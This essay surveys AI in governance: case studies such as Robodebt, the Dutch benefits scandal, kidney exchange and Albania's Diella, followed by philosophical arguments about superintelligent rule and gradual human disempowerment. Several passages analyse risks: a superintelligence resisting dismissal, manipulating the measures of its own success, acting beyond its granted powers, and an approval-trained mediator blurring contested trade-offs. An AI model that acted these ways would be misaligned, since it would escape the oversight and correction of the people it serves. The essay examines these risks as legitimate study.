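The players could vote only on which referee to have, not on whether to have one or what the fund was for. Those who lost the vote collected their money and left. In a country, the 45.5% who voted against a rule would still have to live under it, and might need to change it later. Koster and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that their results support "AI government". They see their method as a way to develop policies that elected people would then decide whether to adopt.

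### Statements that divided groups can accept

An AI system can also help people decide without allocating anything itself. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It mediated between members of small British groups who disagreed about issues such as Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage and childcare.

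Each member first wrote an opinion. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and used a voting rule to pick a winner from the predicted rankings. Members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. The researchers trained the system to maximise the group's approval of its statements.

Tessler and colleagues report that the 5,734 participants in their experiments preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which didn't happen when people only read one another's opinions. The researchers measured approval and agreement, not whether the statements would make good policy. People supplied the opinions and the criticism, and nothing they agreed on was binding.

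People can agree on a statement without settling the hardest part of a budget. Almost everyone might accept that the health ministry should give special attention to the poorest region. But programme B beats programme A only if the weight on that region, *w*, is greater than 4/3, and people who endorse the statement could have in mind 1.2, which favours A, or 1.5, which favours B. A system rewarded for wording that people approve of has an incentive to leave the number out.

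Language models have been demonstrated in deliberation many times, but there are few tests of how well they work, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*. Fish and colleagues proposed a related method in *Generative Social Choice* (2023), which produces several statements so that each large group of people with similar opinions gets its own. A ministry would still have to turn those statements into one budget. A critic in the Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts Tessler and colleagues' results but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. People who argue face to face may learn to live with their opponents, even if they write a worse statement.

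### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and expanded the next year. It used a very simple algorithm to try to recover welfare overpayments, and the government had budgeted for large savings.

The system compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with their yearly income in tax records. When the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, it spread the yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, lost the job, and claimed a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. The system would count 1,000 dollars of earnings in every fortnight. If the benefit fell by 45 cents for each dollar earned, it would calculate an overpayment of 450 dollars a fortnight and bill the person for 5,850 dollars they didn't owe.

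Before Robodebt, staff usually checked such cases and could ask employers for records. Under the new scheme, people had to find the payslips themselves, and these were sometimes years old. The agency went from starting about 20,000 of these reviews a year to starting about 20,000 a week at the scheme's peak.

Officials had early warnings. In 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. Many recipients complained, and tribunal members cancelled debts in individual cases. An appeal would have tested the method in a higher court, but the government did not appeal those decisions and kept using the method on everyone else. In November 2019, it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful.

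The government announced in 2020 that it would refund 721 million Australian dollars for 470,000 debts. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another 475 million in compensation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Officials went ahead even though the department's own lawyers had already seen the legal problem. A superintelligence would presumably see that yearly income can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. But if the objective had still been to save money, it might have been better at finding debts that people couldn't disprove.

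### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. After cases of fraud, politicians demanded strict enforcement, and officials applied the law so harshly that a family could have to repay the whole benefit over a small mistake. For example, a parent who received 10,000 euros but could not prove that they had paid their own 500-euro share might have to repay all 10,000.

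From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that one of the model's risk factors was whether an applicant had Dutch citizenship, and that officials did not learn why an application had received a high score. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way.

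The model selected which families to examine, but people had set the penalty and decided what counted as proof. A more accurate model would have flagged fewer innocent families, but it wouldn't have helped a family that owed a huge sum because of a small mistake.

Parents could go to court, but the highest administrative court supported the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019. A lawyer for some of the families noticed a pattern in the cases, and the national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. Journalists and two persistent members of parliament then uncovered much of the rest. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the families had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. It had promised at least 30,000 euros to each wronged family, and tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation.

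### Kidney exchange

Many patients who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to give one but whose blood or tissue type doesn't match. Suppose one patient has blood type B and a donor with type A, while another has type A and a donor with type B. Each donor can give a kidney to the other's relative instead of their own.

An algorithm is useful in kidney exchange because one swap can prevent others. Suppose pair 1 could swap with pair 2, pair 2 with pair 3, and pair 3 with pair 4. If pairs 2 and 3 swap, only two patients get kidneys, because pairs 1 and 4 have nobody left to swap with. If pair 1 swaps with pair 2 and pair 3 swaps with pair 4, all four patients get kidneys. With 300 pairs, there are 44,850 possible two-way swaps to check, as well as longer exchanges. The economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver set out a method in *Kidney Exchange* (2004), and several countries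 now run kidney exchange programmes.

Transplant specialists set the objectives, within limits that politicians choose. Almost every country bans the sale of organs, and the US Congress passed a law in 2007 to make clear that a swap was not a sale. The British programme looks for as many transplants as possible, but it also favours arrangements in which a two-way swap can still go ahead if a three-way exchange fails. It considers scores for factors such as how hard a patient is to match only after applying those two criteria.

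Laboratories test each proposed match before surgery, which catches most errors while they are still harmless. Doctors, donors and patients can each refuse a match. If any of them does, the programme loses that match, but the patient still has the donor they came with and can usually enter the next round.

Kidney exchange still has some of the problems of central planning. Some American hospitals matched their easy pairs internally and sent the difficult ones to shared programmes, which reduced the total number of transplants. People also disagree about how much priority to give patients who are hard to match, but these disputes are limited because nearly everyone who joins wants the same thing. Allocating kidneys from people who have died is more contentious, because giving a kidney to one patient means refusing it to another.

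### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI "minister" called Diella and said it would award all public contracts. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* quotes his promise that tenders would be 100% free of corruption, but adds that the government gave no details of how people would supervise the system or stop anyone from manipulating it. Diella had started earlier that year as a chatbot that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. The state's information technology agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*.

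Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports Rama's argument that technology has no friends and accepts no favours, while Albania is "a country of cousins". This is a reasonable argument for having software compare bids. But an official can write the requirements to suit a cousin's company, and a system that applied them perfectly would then choose that company.

In Diella's first year, the actress Anila Bisha, who had lent the chatbot her face and voice, sued the government for using them in a ministerial role. Her contract covered only the website and ended on 31 December 2025, according to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*. The government called the claim unreasonable. In early 2026, a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to continue.

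The more serious trouble concerns the agency that built Diella, which by September 2026 was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders (ABC Color, *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA*, 2026). Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. These allegations are about people at the agency, not decisions that Diella made.

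Rama still defends the project. He told the UN General Assembly on 25 September that Albania created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026), a much more modest aim than awarding every public contract. No public evaluation seems to show that Diella has made any tender cheaper or less corrupt, so the project is better evidence that an incorruptible machine appeals to people than of how well one would work.

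### Why some systems worked

Participants in kidney exchange shared its objective. Robodebt seemed to have a shared objective too, since most people agree that the state should recover money it has overpaid. But the government was also counting on savings, and false debts would add to them as long as people paid. The Dutch tax authority's aim of stopping fraud was also popular, but few people would have defended its penalty for an honest mistake.

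A narrow task helps because people can test the result. A laboratory, for example, can check before a transplant whether a kidney is likely to suit the patient. But Robodebt and the Dutch model also had narrow tasks, so a narrow task is not enough to make a system safe.

Both failed systems also had formal routes of appeal. In Australia, people won their cases, but the agency kept applying the same rule to everyone else. In the Netherlands, the courts accepted the harsh rule for years. The burden of proof fell on people who often had little money and had lost their records. In kidney exchange, by contrast, nothing happens until everyone involved has agreed.

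These are only a few cases, and Robodebt and the Dutch scandal are famous because they went so badly. Still, they suggest that an algorithm's sophistication matters less than whether the people it affects can stop it before it does harm, and whether one successful complaint corrects the rule for everyone. A government could build that kind of correction into a much larger system. Letting people stop a decision in advance is harder to extend to a national budget, because a patient can refuse a kidney and wait for another, but a taxpayer who objects to the budget still has to pay.

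## Why democracy might matter even if AI decides better

Taxpayers who have to pay for a budget they oppose can reasonably ask what gave anyone the right to impose it. In a democracy, part of the usual answer is that they had the same vote as everyone else. Some arguments for democracy would fail if a superintelligence chose better policies than any elected government. Some philosophers' arguments imply that it should then rule, while others imply that people would still have a claim to decide for themselves.

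### The case for the better judge

The philosopher Jason Brennan made a well-known case for rule by the competent in *Against Democracy* (2016). If a jury convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence, the defendant has a complaint even if the jurors meant well, because they carelessly used great power over the defendant's life. Brennan thinks voters often do the same. Under his "competence principle", it is presumably unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property through decisions that are incompetent or in bad faith, so a state should normally switch to a more competent method if one is available.

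Brennan wanted to give more power to people who know more, a system called epistocracy. He suggested giving extra votes to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge. He also suggested collecting everyone's preferences and test scores, then estimating statistically how the public would vote if it were well informed. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes a superintelligent ruler as the same argument taken to its logical extreme.

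In *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, Arandjelović argues that people should use AI to help replace democracy, not to protect it. He thinks the aim should be to govern for the people rather than to have them govern. He points out that voting is already unequal, since children can't vote and foreigners can't vote in a country's elections, yet nobody concludes that either group matters less. He also notes that nobody proposes a popular vote on whether to approve a new drug, and he thinks most political decisions need at least as much expertise.

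The comparison with children is weaker than it looks, because children get the vote when they grow up. An adult who lost the vote for knowing too little might never get it back, and would have more reason to feel insulted.

Arandjelović still rejects letting AI make laws, at least if it isn't sentient. He prefers a mixed constitution, in which elected bodies decide some matters, expert bodies decide others, and citizens can call a referendum to suspend the normal arrangements. He argues that political decisions involve value judgements that nobody can reduce to formal rules, and cites Arrow's theorem. But the theorem limits human legislatures too, so it is not a reason to prefer them to AI. Someone who accepts the rest of his argument could fairly ask why he excludes AI, which might be the most competent judge.

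Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, defends letting AI choose policies. He argues that a society's basic values set the standard for judging its policies, and that the state should carry out whichever policies meet that standard best. He assumes that AI will be better than people at finding those policies in some areas. He then imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box". People give the box goals and limits, and its decisions beat those of human experts in rigorous tests, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra concludes that a society could use such a box if people kept control of its goals and could override it. He was thinking of near-future technology, but a superintelligence might look much like this box to the people using it.

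### Knowing better and being in charge

A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking, but has no right to search the patient's house for cigarettes. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that people who know better are entitled to give orders.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher sets out the argument that Estlund attacks. The argument is that some outcomes are better than others whatever people vote for, and some people are better at recognising them, so decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people make them. Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics but denies that this gives them authority. In his view, power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are. For instance, people could object to extra votes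 for graduates, who might know more economics but also share the prejudices of their class.

The doctor example shows less than it seems to, because taxpayers can't refuse a budget the way patients can refuse treatment. Somebody will be in charge, so the practical question is which arrangement people could reasonably accept.

If a superintelligence had a long public record of accurate forecasts, its expertise on facts would be hard to dispute. It would have no such record on the health ministry's *w*, the weight on a year of life in the poorest region, because there is no agreed right answer to check its choice against. So on factual questions, better AI would weaken Estlund's argument that people can reasonably reject the experts, but no improvement in AI would remove his distinction between expertise and authority.

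### Arguments that a good enough AI would defeat

Many people value democracy for its results. Compared with other systems, democracies tend to respect human rights, settle conflicts peacefully and limit inequality. Lechterman observes that anyone who values democracy only for these results would have to accept an AI ruler that reliably did better, once people had solved problems such as bias and hacking. On this view, handing over power would even be a moral obligation.

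The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against rule by "guardians" partly because no group of people has ever shown that it has the necessary knowledge and virtue. As Rost notes, a superintelligence might have that knowledge, so critics of guardianship would need another objection.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, defends democracy by arguing that large and varied groups can make better decisions than experts. Part of her argument is mathematical. If three people vote on a question with a right answer, and each has a 60% chance of getting it right, the majority will be right about 65% of the time. With 101 people, this rises to about 98%. The calculation assumes that they make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all read the same news.

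Landemore's argument also relies on the benefits of diversity. Suppose ten engineers want to stop a road from flooding, and all think of installing bigger drains. A farmer who knows about a blocked ditch upstream would help them more than an eleventh engineer.

This defence probably fails against a superintelligence. A system that was right 99% of the time would be right more often than even the 101 voters, and it could consider far more approaches than ten engineers. Rost says Landemore's argument assumes that everyone in the group has a human mind, and nobody has shown that it also works against a very different kind of mind. The farmer's knowledge of the ditch would still be useful, but she could share it with the system without having a vote. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) claims that deliberation produces solutions beyond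 those of generative AI alone. That may be true of present systems, but it would be surprising if it were true of a superintelligence.

Lechterman explains that many democratic theorists also value discussion because they think people need to argue with others to find out what they want and to separate their considered views from impulses and prejudices. A superintelligence might predict where such a discussion would end, but people would not have changed their minds without having it.

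### Arguments about what people can check

In practice, somebody would have to find out whether AI decides better, and keep checking that it still does, rather than assume it as in a thought experiment.

#### Removing a bad ruler

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that we should start by asking how to stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage, rather than who should rule. The natural answer to "Who should rule?" is "the best", which leaves people helpless if those rulers turn out to be bad. For Popper, the chief virtue of democracy is that people can remove a government without bloodshed. Voters don't have to be wise to do this, as long as they notice when things are going badly.

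Suppose, using invented figures, that a superintelligence does 10 units more good each year than an elected government would. Each year it also has a 1% chance of going wrong, after which it does 100 units of harm a year. If voters can replace it with a working system after one bad year, its average benefit is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9 units a year. If they can't remove it, it has about a 40% chance of having gone wrong by the fiftieth year, and the average result for that year is a loss of about 33 units.

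A system that could never go wrong wouldn't need this safeguard, but people couldn't be sure they had such a system. Voters might also dismiss a good system by mistake. With these figures, they would lose 10 units for each year without it, a small loss compared with being stuck with a bad one.

The power to remove a ruler also has to work in practice. Rost gives the example of ancient Rome, where the Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. But he was one man, and Roman society could have shamed or punished him if he had refused to go.

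Rost considers three reasons why a superintelligence might let people dismiss it. It might value accepting correction, but developers don't yet know how to ensure that. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system that capable. Or it might be too weak to resist, but then it would hardly count as a superintelligence. Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that it would decide for itself to accept correction because it needed people's trust to govern well.

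#### Judging by results

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers perhaps the best case that an AI ruler could be legitimate. Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people act more in line with the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. They need to be able to judge its record, but not to understand how it reaches its decisions. Legislators judge a central bank in a similar way when they compare inflation with the bank's target.

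Rost sees two difficulties. If one system changed the whole economy, people would have no similar economy without the system to compare it with. The system could also anticipate how people would measure its success and influence the figures. A government could partly solve the first problem by using the system in only some regions. To solve the second, auditors would have to choose measures that the system could not easily manipulate, though it would probably understand those measures better than they did.

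#### Reasons people can follow

Rawls thought that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. He also thought that people who use that power should be able to justify it with reasons other citizens can understand and accept. Habermas thought that laws should come out of discussion among free and equal citizens. A superintelligence might satisfy Rawls by explaining a law clearly, but Habermas would still object if citizens had taken no part in making it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce law, which would challenge theories that base the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins.

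Danaher combines both concerns. He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms organise decisions and limit how far people can take part in them. The term doesn't cover AI systems that seize power for themselves. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. Growing use of algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) treats this argument as the model example of an attempt to justify the common intuition that rule by algorithm would be illegitimate.

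Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products end up side by side. The workers know this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the algorithm. Danaher thinks citizens need to understand public decisions better than that. If an algorithm selects people for tax audits, citizens should be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, not just know that it looks for likely tax evaders.

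Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure, so he doesn't conclude that governments should get rid of such systems. Algorithms can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and careful design might make them less biased than officials. A government has to weigh these benefits against the loss of understanding and participation.

Some systems are hard to understand only because people keep them secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, but required warnings about its limits. The developer treated the program's workings as a trade secret, a problem that disclosure could have fixed. Rost distinguishes this secrecy from reasoning that nobody could follow even with full access to it, which is what he expects from a superintelligence. He argues that restricting a superintelligence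 to reasoning people understand would remove the advantage that made them want it.

This overlooks that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 works. Similarly, officials could check that a budget stays within its limits without repeating the search that produced it. But they couldn't easily check a forecast of how a school reform would affect wages in thirty years. A convincing explanation could also leave out the real reason for a decision. Rost acknowledges that his conclusion about legitimacy would change considerably if better tools could make the system's reasoning understandable.

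### Arguments that hold however well AI decides

The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends democracy because it treats people as equals in a way that they can see. People disagree about what is fair and often misjudge one another's interests, so they need a visible sign that everyone counts equally, and giving each person one vote provides it. Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, is more concerned with social standing. He argues that people are in an inferior position if someone has power over them and they have no equal share in that power, even if that person is kind. Neither argument assumes that voters choose good policies.

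Both arguments clearly rule out a human dictator, but they may not rule out an AI one. Lechterman points out that an "algocrat" wouldn't be a member of society or enjoy social privileges, so its rule need not place any person above another. Sætra adds that people would be equally free to debate society's goals and equally excluded from making detailed policy. If equality were all that mattered, even deciding by coin toss would be acceptable, since everyone would have the same influence.

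The reply works only if no person controls the system. In practice, somebody would own the computers, write the objective and decide when to change it. Danaher notes that if a human elite controls the algorithms, the problem of elite rule returns. Christiano's argument also requires that people can see they are treated equally, and Rost doubts they could if the system were far beyond their understanding.

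AI could also take over much of a politician's work while keeping citizens' influence more equal. The physicist César Hidalgo proposes giving each citizen a bot, trained on that citizen's views, to negotiate laws with everyone else's bots. Lechterman objects that this could favour people with more education and free time, and that it leaves out debate between citizens.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom is more relevant to a system outside anyone's control. Pettit argues that a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By the same reasoning, even a perfectly kind superintelligence would dominate people who could not effectively challenge and control it, because they would depend on its goodwill for good decisions.

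However, a superintelligence with no official role might have just as much power to interfere in people's lives. Rost explains that people who share Pettit's view usually respond to domination by reforming institutions. Such reforms would not help much if the domination came from the gap in ability itself. Pettit's argument would then be a reason not to build such a system, or to find a way to restrain it, whether or not it held office.

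Another objection is that people would no longer govern themselves. If parents chose their adult daughter's job, home and husband, and chose better than she would have, she could still complain that her life wasn't her own. Lechterman describes a similar argument about democracy, that people might feel alienated from a society whose laws did not come from their own choices, even if those laws served their interests.

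One vote among millions doesn't give anyone much control over the laws, and someone who always votes for the losing side has even less. Sætra similarly responds to Aristotle's view that people need political activity to live well by pointing out that few citizens take much part in politics now. Lechterman is unsure how important self-government is, and thinks many people might trade it for a large reduction in injustice. That seems right, since a parent whose child would die under the elected government's health policy but live under the AI's could reasonably choose to give up self-government.

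### Keeping AI to a limited role

Sætra wants to keep the benefits of both systems by letting people choose society's goals and letting AI find the policies to achieve them. He thinks this could increase participation, because a debate about basic values is easier to join than one about the details of tax law. The 2020 address *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* uses a similar distinction from computer science between policy, which is what a system should do, and mechanism, which is how it does it. Under this principle, AI could help carry out policy but would have no legitimate role in defining it.

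The line is hard to draw in the health ministry's budget, because people may learn how much they care about fairness between regions only when they see what they would have to give up for it. If the AI settled that trade-off as a technical detail, it would be choosing *w*. Sætra himself accepts that technical issues are also political. According to the University of Oslo, he has since argued that people may need new and stronger defences of human involvement in politics.

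Rost examines a superintelligence with limited powers in more detail. It would have authority over one area, such as checking whether countries keep to a treaty. Human institutions could override it, and its authority would expire unless they renewed it. Rost also assumes it at least tries to do its job. He applies six tests to this arrangement.

| Test | What the test requires | Rost's finding |
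|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can follow the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and a solution needs new political theory |
| Accountability | People can see what it does, demand answers and impose penalties | Depends on technical progress |
| Correction | People can override it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Citizens can challenge and control it | Fails, and a solution needs new political theory |
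| Limited scope | It does only what other institutions can't | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Government can continue if it breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Existing institutions can fail one of these tests and still pass others. A central bank might be secretive, for example, but legislators can question its governor and eventually appoint a new one. With a superintelligence, Rost expects several safeguards to fail together, because they all require people who can judge its work.

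Rost also expects the limits on the AI's authority to weaken. Legislatures might put it in charge of more areas because it did well in the first. It might act outside its powers in an emergency and get approval afterwards, or its area might turn out to overlap with others. Courts could enforce the limits, and several AI systems could check one another. Rost considers only a single system, but accepts that several might be more resilient and pose less risk of domination.

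The tests come from democratic theory, so they may seem designed to fail an AI ruler. Rost replies that they aren't, because existing institutions get mixed results on them. This only partly answers the objection, because a test can be fair for central banks and still be impossible for anything much cleverer than people to pass. His framework is more useful for showing which failures engineers or lawmakers might fix than for convincing someone who cares only about results.

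### What the public says

Surveys suggest that support for AI in government depends heavily on what people think it would do. In 2019, IE University in Spain surveyed about 2,500 adults in eight European countries on whether they favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour. Support was 43% in the Netherlands and 31% in both Germany and the United Kingdom.

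The university's 2021 survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries, which found 51% support among Europeans, used a different question. The question was about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving their seats to an AI with access to their data. Support was 66% in Spain, 59% in Italy and 56% in Estonia, but most people opposed the idea in Germany (54%), the Netherlands (56%) and the United Kingdom (69%).

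The overall rise from 25% to 51% is weak evidence that Europeans changed their minds. The later survey covered a different set of countries, and it asked about a parliament that would keep some human politicians. British support was 31% in both surveys. If the 2021 sample was split evenly between countries, it had only about 250 people per country, so each national figure could easily be off by six points.

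In the university's 2024 survey of about 3,000 Europeans, 79% supported using AI for public services such as managing traffic, but 64% opposed using it to decide on parole. Most people agree that traffic should flow smoothly, while parole decisions require judging how much risk is acceptable and what a prisoner deserves.

In an experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge decisions about the European Union's budget made by politicians, by AI, or by both together. People thought the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide alone, gave citizens the most say. They rated the process and results about as highly when politicians worked with AI as when politicians decided alone, but tended to see AI deciding alone as illegitimate.

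Political circumstances may also affect people's answers. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* describes a study of 703 people in Israel during a crisis over the government's planned reforms. People on the left supported AI in government more than people on the right did. The left was in opposition at the time, so some left-wing participants may have favoured AI mainly as an alternative to the current government.

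These studies measure whether people accept a government, which is different from whether it has a right to rule. Acceptance still matters in practice. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) cites research showing that people are more willing to accept decisions that go against them when authorities explain their reasons and treat them with respect. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis. He compares AI to social media, which made it much easier for people to publish their views but also made them question why a few companies should set the rules.

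Abiri recommends making the rules for AI through institutions that people already recognise, explaining those rules in familiar terms, and giving people a real chance to appeal. A superintelligence might be persuasive enough to win public support without any of this, so that support alone would not show that it deserved to rule.

Formal human control may have little effect if people stop using it. In Poland, an algorithm recommended how to allocate resources to increase employment, and clerks were supposed to review its recommendations. According to *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, the clerks questioned fewer than 1% of them.

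## How people could lose political influence without deciding to

The Polish clerks who hardly ever questioned their algorithm still had the power to overrule it. Under gradual disempowerment, a whole country could end up in a similar position. It would keep its elections and courts, but AI systems would take over the work that had given citizens influence over their government.

### Why governments answer to citizens

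Governments pay attention to the people they govern partly because of constitutions and elections, and partly because they need those people's cooperation. Soldiers and police enforce a government's orders, officials run its offices, and taxpayers fund it, and any of these groups can refuse. In 1917, soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds their officers had told them to shoot, and the Tsar gave up his throne within days.

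In *These Parchment Barriers* (August 2026), Dean Ball argues that AI could end this dependence. Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how to preserve a free society as AI advances, though he writes in his own name. He thinks autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and police, software could replace most officials, and the output of data centres could replace wages as the main source of tax. Governments would then no longer need a bargain with society as a whole, and people could lose their influence even if they kept voting. The title comes from James Madison, who called written limits on power "parchment barriers" and doubted they would be enough to prevent tyranny.

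### Why elites extended the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) presents a model of how ordinary people's power to cause trouble became a legal right to vote. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich elites who controlled parliament feared a revolution and had no other way to make a believable promise of redistribution, so they shared the vote with people who were likely to tax them. Britain widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927.

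Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy of Institutions and Development*, his lectures at MIT, gives a simple version. The rich receive a share θ of all income, and a revolt would destroy a share *µ* of the economy's output. Without a revolt, the citizens get 1 − θ. After one, they get everything that is left, which is 1 − *µ*. A revolt therefore pays if

θ > *µ*

Suppose, using invented figures, that output is 100, the rich receive 60 of it, and a revolt would destroy 40. The citizens have 40 now. After a revolt they would have the remaining 60 and the rich would have nothing, so the rich would rather pay them not to revolt. If the rich can usefully transfer at most 25 a year through taxes, a transfer of that size would give the citizens 65, more than they would get by revolting.

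But the rich will stop paying once the crowds have gone. If citizens can organise a serious threat only one year in five, they can expect an extra 25 in those years and nothing extra in the others, or 5 a year on average. That gives them an average income of 45, which is less than the 60 they could get by revolting now, so they revolt. Giving citizens the vote solves this problem because a majority can then set taxes in quiet years too. The citizens get 65 every year, and the rich keep 35.

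Surprisingly, well-organised citizens may therefore be less likely to get the vote. If they could threaten a revolt nine years in ten, the payments would average 22.5 a year, and the citizens would have 62.5 without any change to the constitution. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why nineteenth-century Germany, with the most developed socialist party of its time, introduced a welfare state. Acemoglu also considers citizens who punish a broken promise by revolting at the next opportunity. The rich can then credibly offer some money in quiet years, but only up to a limit.

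The British figures fit the model fairly well. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all of it, inequality in England and Wales rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. But part of the fall came from growing numbers of skilled workers. The franchise may also have widened because elites changed their values, rival factions wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these contributed, especially to votes for women, but they think the threat of revolution mattered most in giving the vote to poorer people in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

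### Adding automation to the model

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a revolt always succeeds. If it succeeds only with probability *p*, and failure leaves the citizens with nothing, a revolt pays when

*p*(1 − *µ*) > 1 − θ

Automation affects both sides of this condition. Replacing workers lowers citizens' income, which gives them more reason to revolt. Replacing soldiers and police lowers *p*. In the table, a revolt still destroys 40 units out of 100.

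| Situation | Chance of success | Citizens' income without a revolt | Expected income from a revolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do most of the work and serve in the army | 100% | 40 | 60 |
| AI does most of the work, but people serve in the army | 100% | 10 | 60 |
| AI does most of the work and controls the army | 10% | 10 | 6 |

In the last case, the citizens are much poorer than in the first and would still lose by revolting, so the rich have no need to offer them anything. The order of events could matter a great deal. If AI replaced office workers long before it could police the streets, governments would face an angry population that they still depended on for protection, and might make lasting concessions. If AI became able to do both at the same time, people might never have the chance to win those concessions.

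Workers can also put pressure on a government without violence by going on strike. A general strike is a disaster for employers if workers produce 60 of the 100 units, but employers might hardly notice it if AI systems produce 95.

The model is less helpful for countries where people can already vote, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away. They acknowledge that coups happen, but think it is relatively hard to exclude people once they can vote and have formed parties. In Acemoglu's argument, citizens accept the vote in place of a revolt because legal power lasts longer than the power of a crowd, but it doesn't have to last forever. Argentina went back and forth between democracy and military rule during the twentieth century, even while its rulers still needed workers and soldiers.

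### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning beyond the state. They argue that large social systems serve people partly because people control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't work without people. AI could weaken both kinds of influence at once. In their account, ordinary improvements in AI and ordinary decisions to use it would be enough to cause this, without a sudden takeover or an AI system that plots to seize power.

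People have economic influence because they earn and spend money. If AI does their jobs better and more cheaply, wages fall as a share of income, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. The economy could still be growing fast. If households' share of all spending fell from 60% to 10%, a builder might earn more from data centres than from houses, and a power company might offer a farmer more for the land than crops could earn. Each sale would be voluntary, but people without land or shares could find it harder to afford a home.

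Culture has depended on people even more, because until recently only people could produce and pass on stories, songs and political ideas. Ideas that badly harmed the people who held them tended to die out with those people. AI systems can now write stories and choose which ones readers see, and other AI systems increasingly read them. An idea could then spread widely without being good for anyone. Many people may also come to rely on AI companions for conversation and advice, and those companions could shape what their users want from politics.

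Ball describes how the state depends on people. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state funded mostly by taxes on AI would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated, healthy or content, since it could collect the same revenue either way.

A loss of influence in one of these areas can cause losses in the others. Suppose a few AI companies earn most of a country's income. They can pay for more lobbying than anyone else, and they also run the systems that most people use to learn about politics. Voters hear many good arguments for letting AI run more of the economy and few against. The government relaxes its rules, the companies grow, and the treasury relies on them for even more of its revenue, all while elections continue.

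Repairing damage in one area can also make another worse. A government could tax AI companies to pay everyone a basic income, which would help people who had lost their wages. But those people would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would depend on the companies rather than on them.

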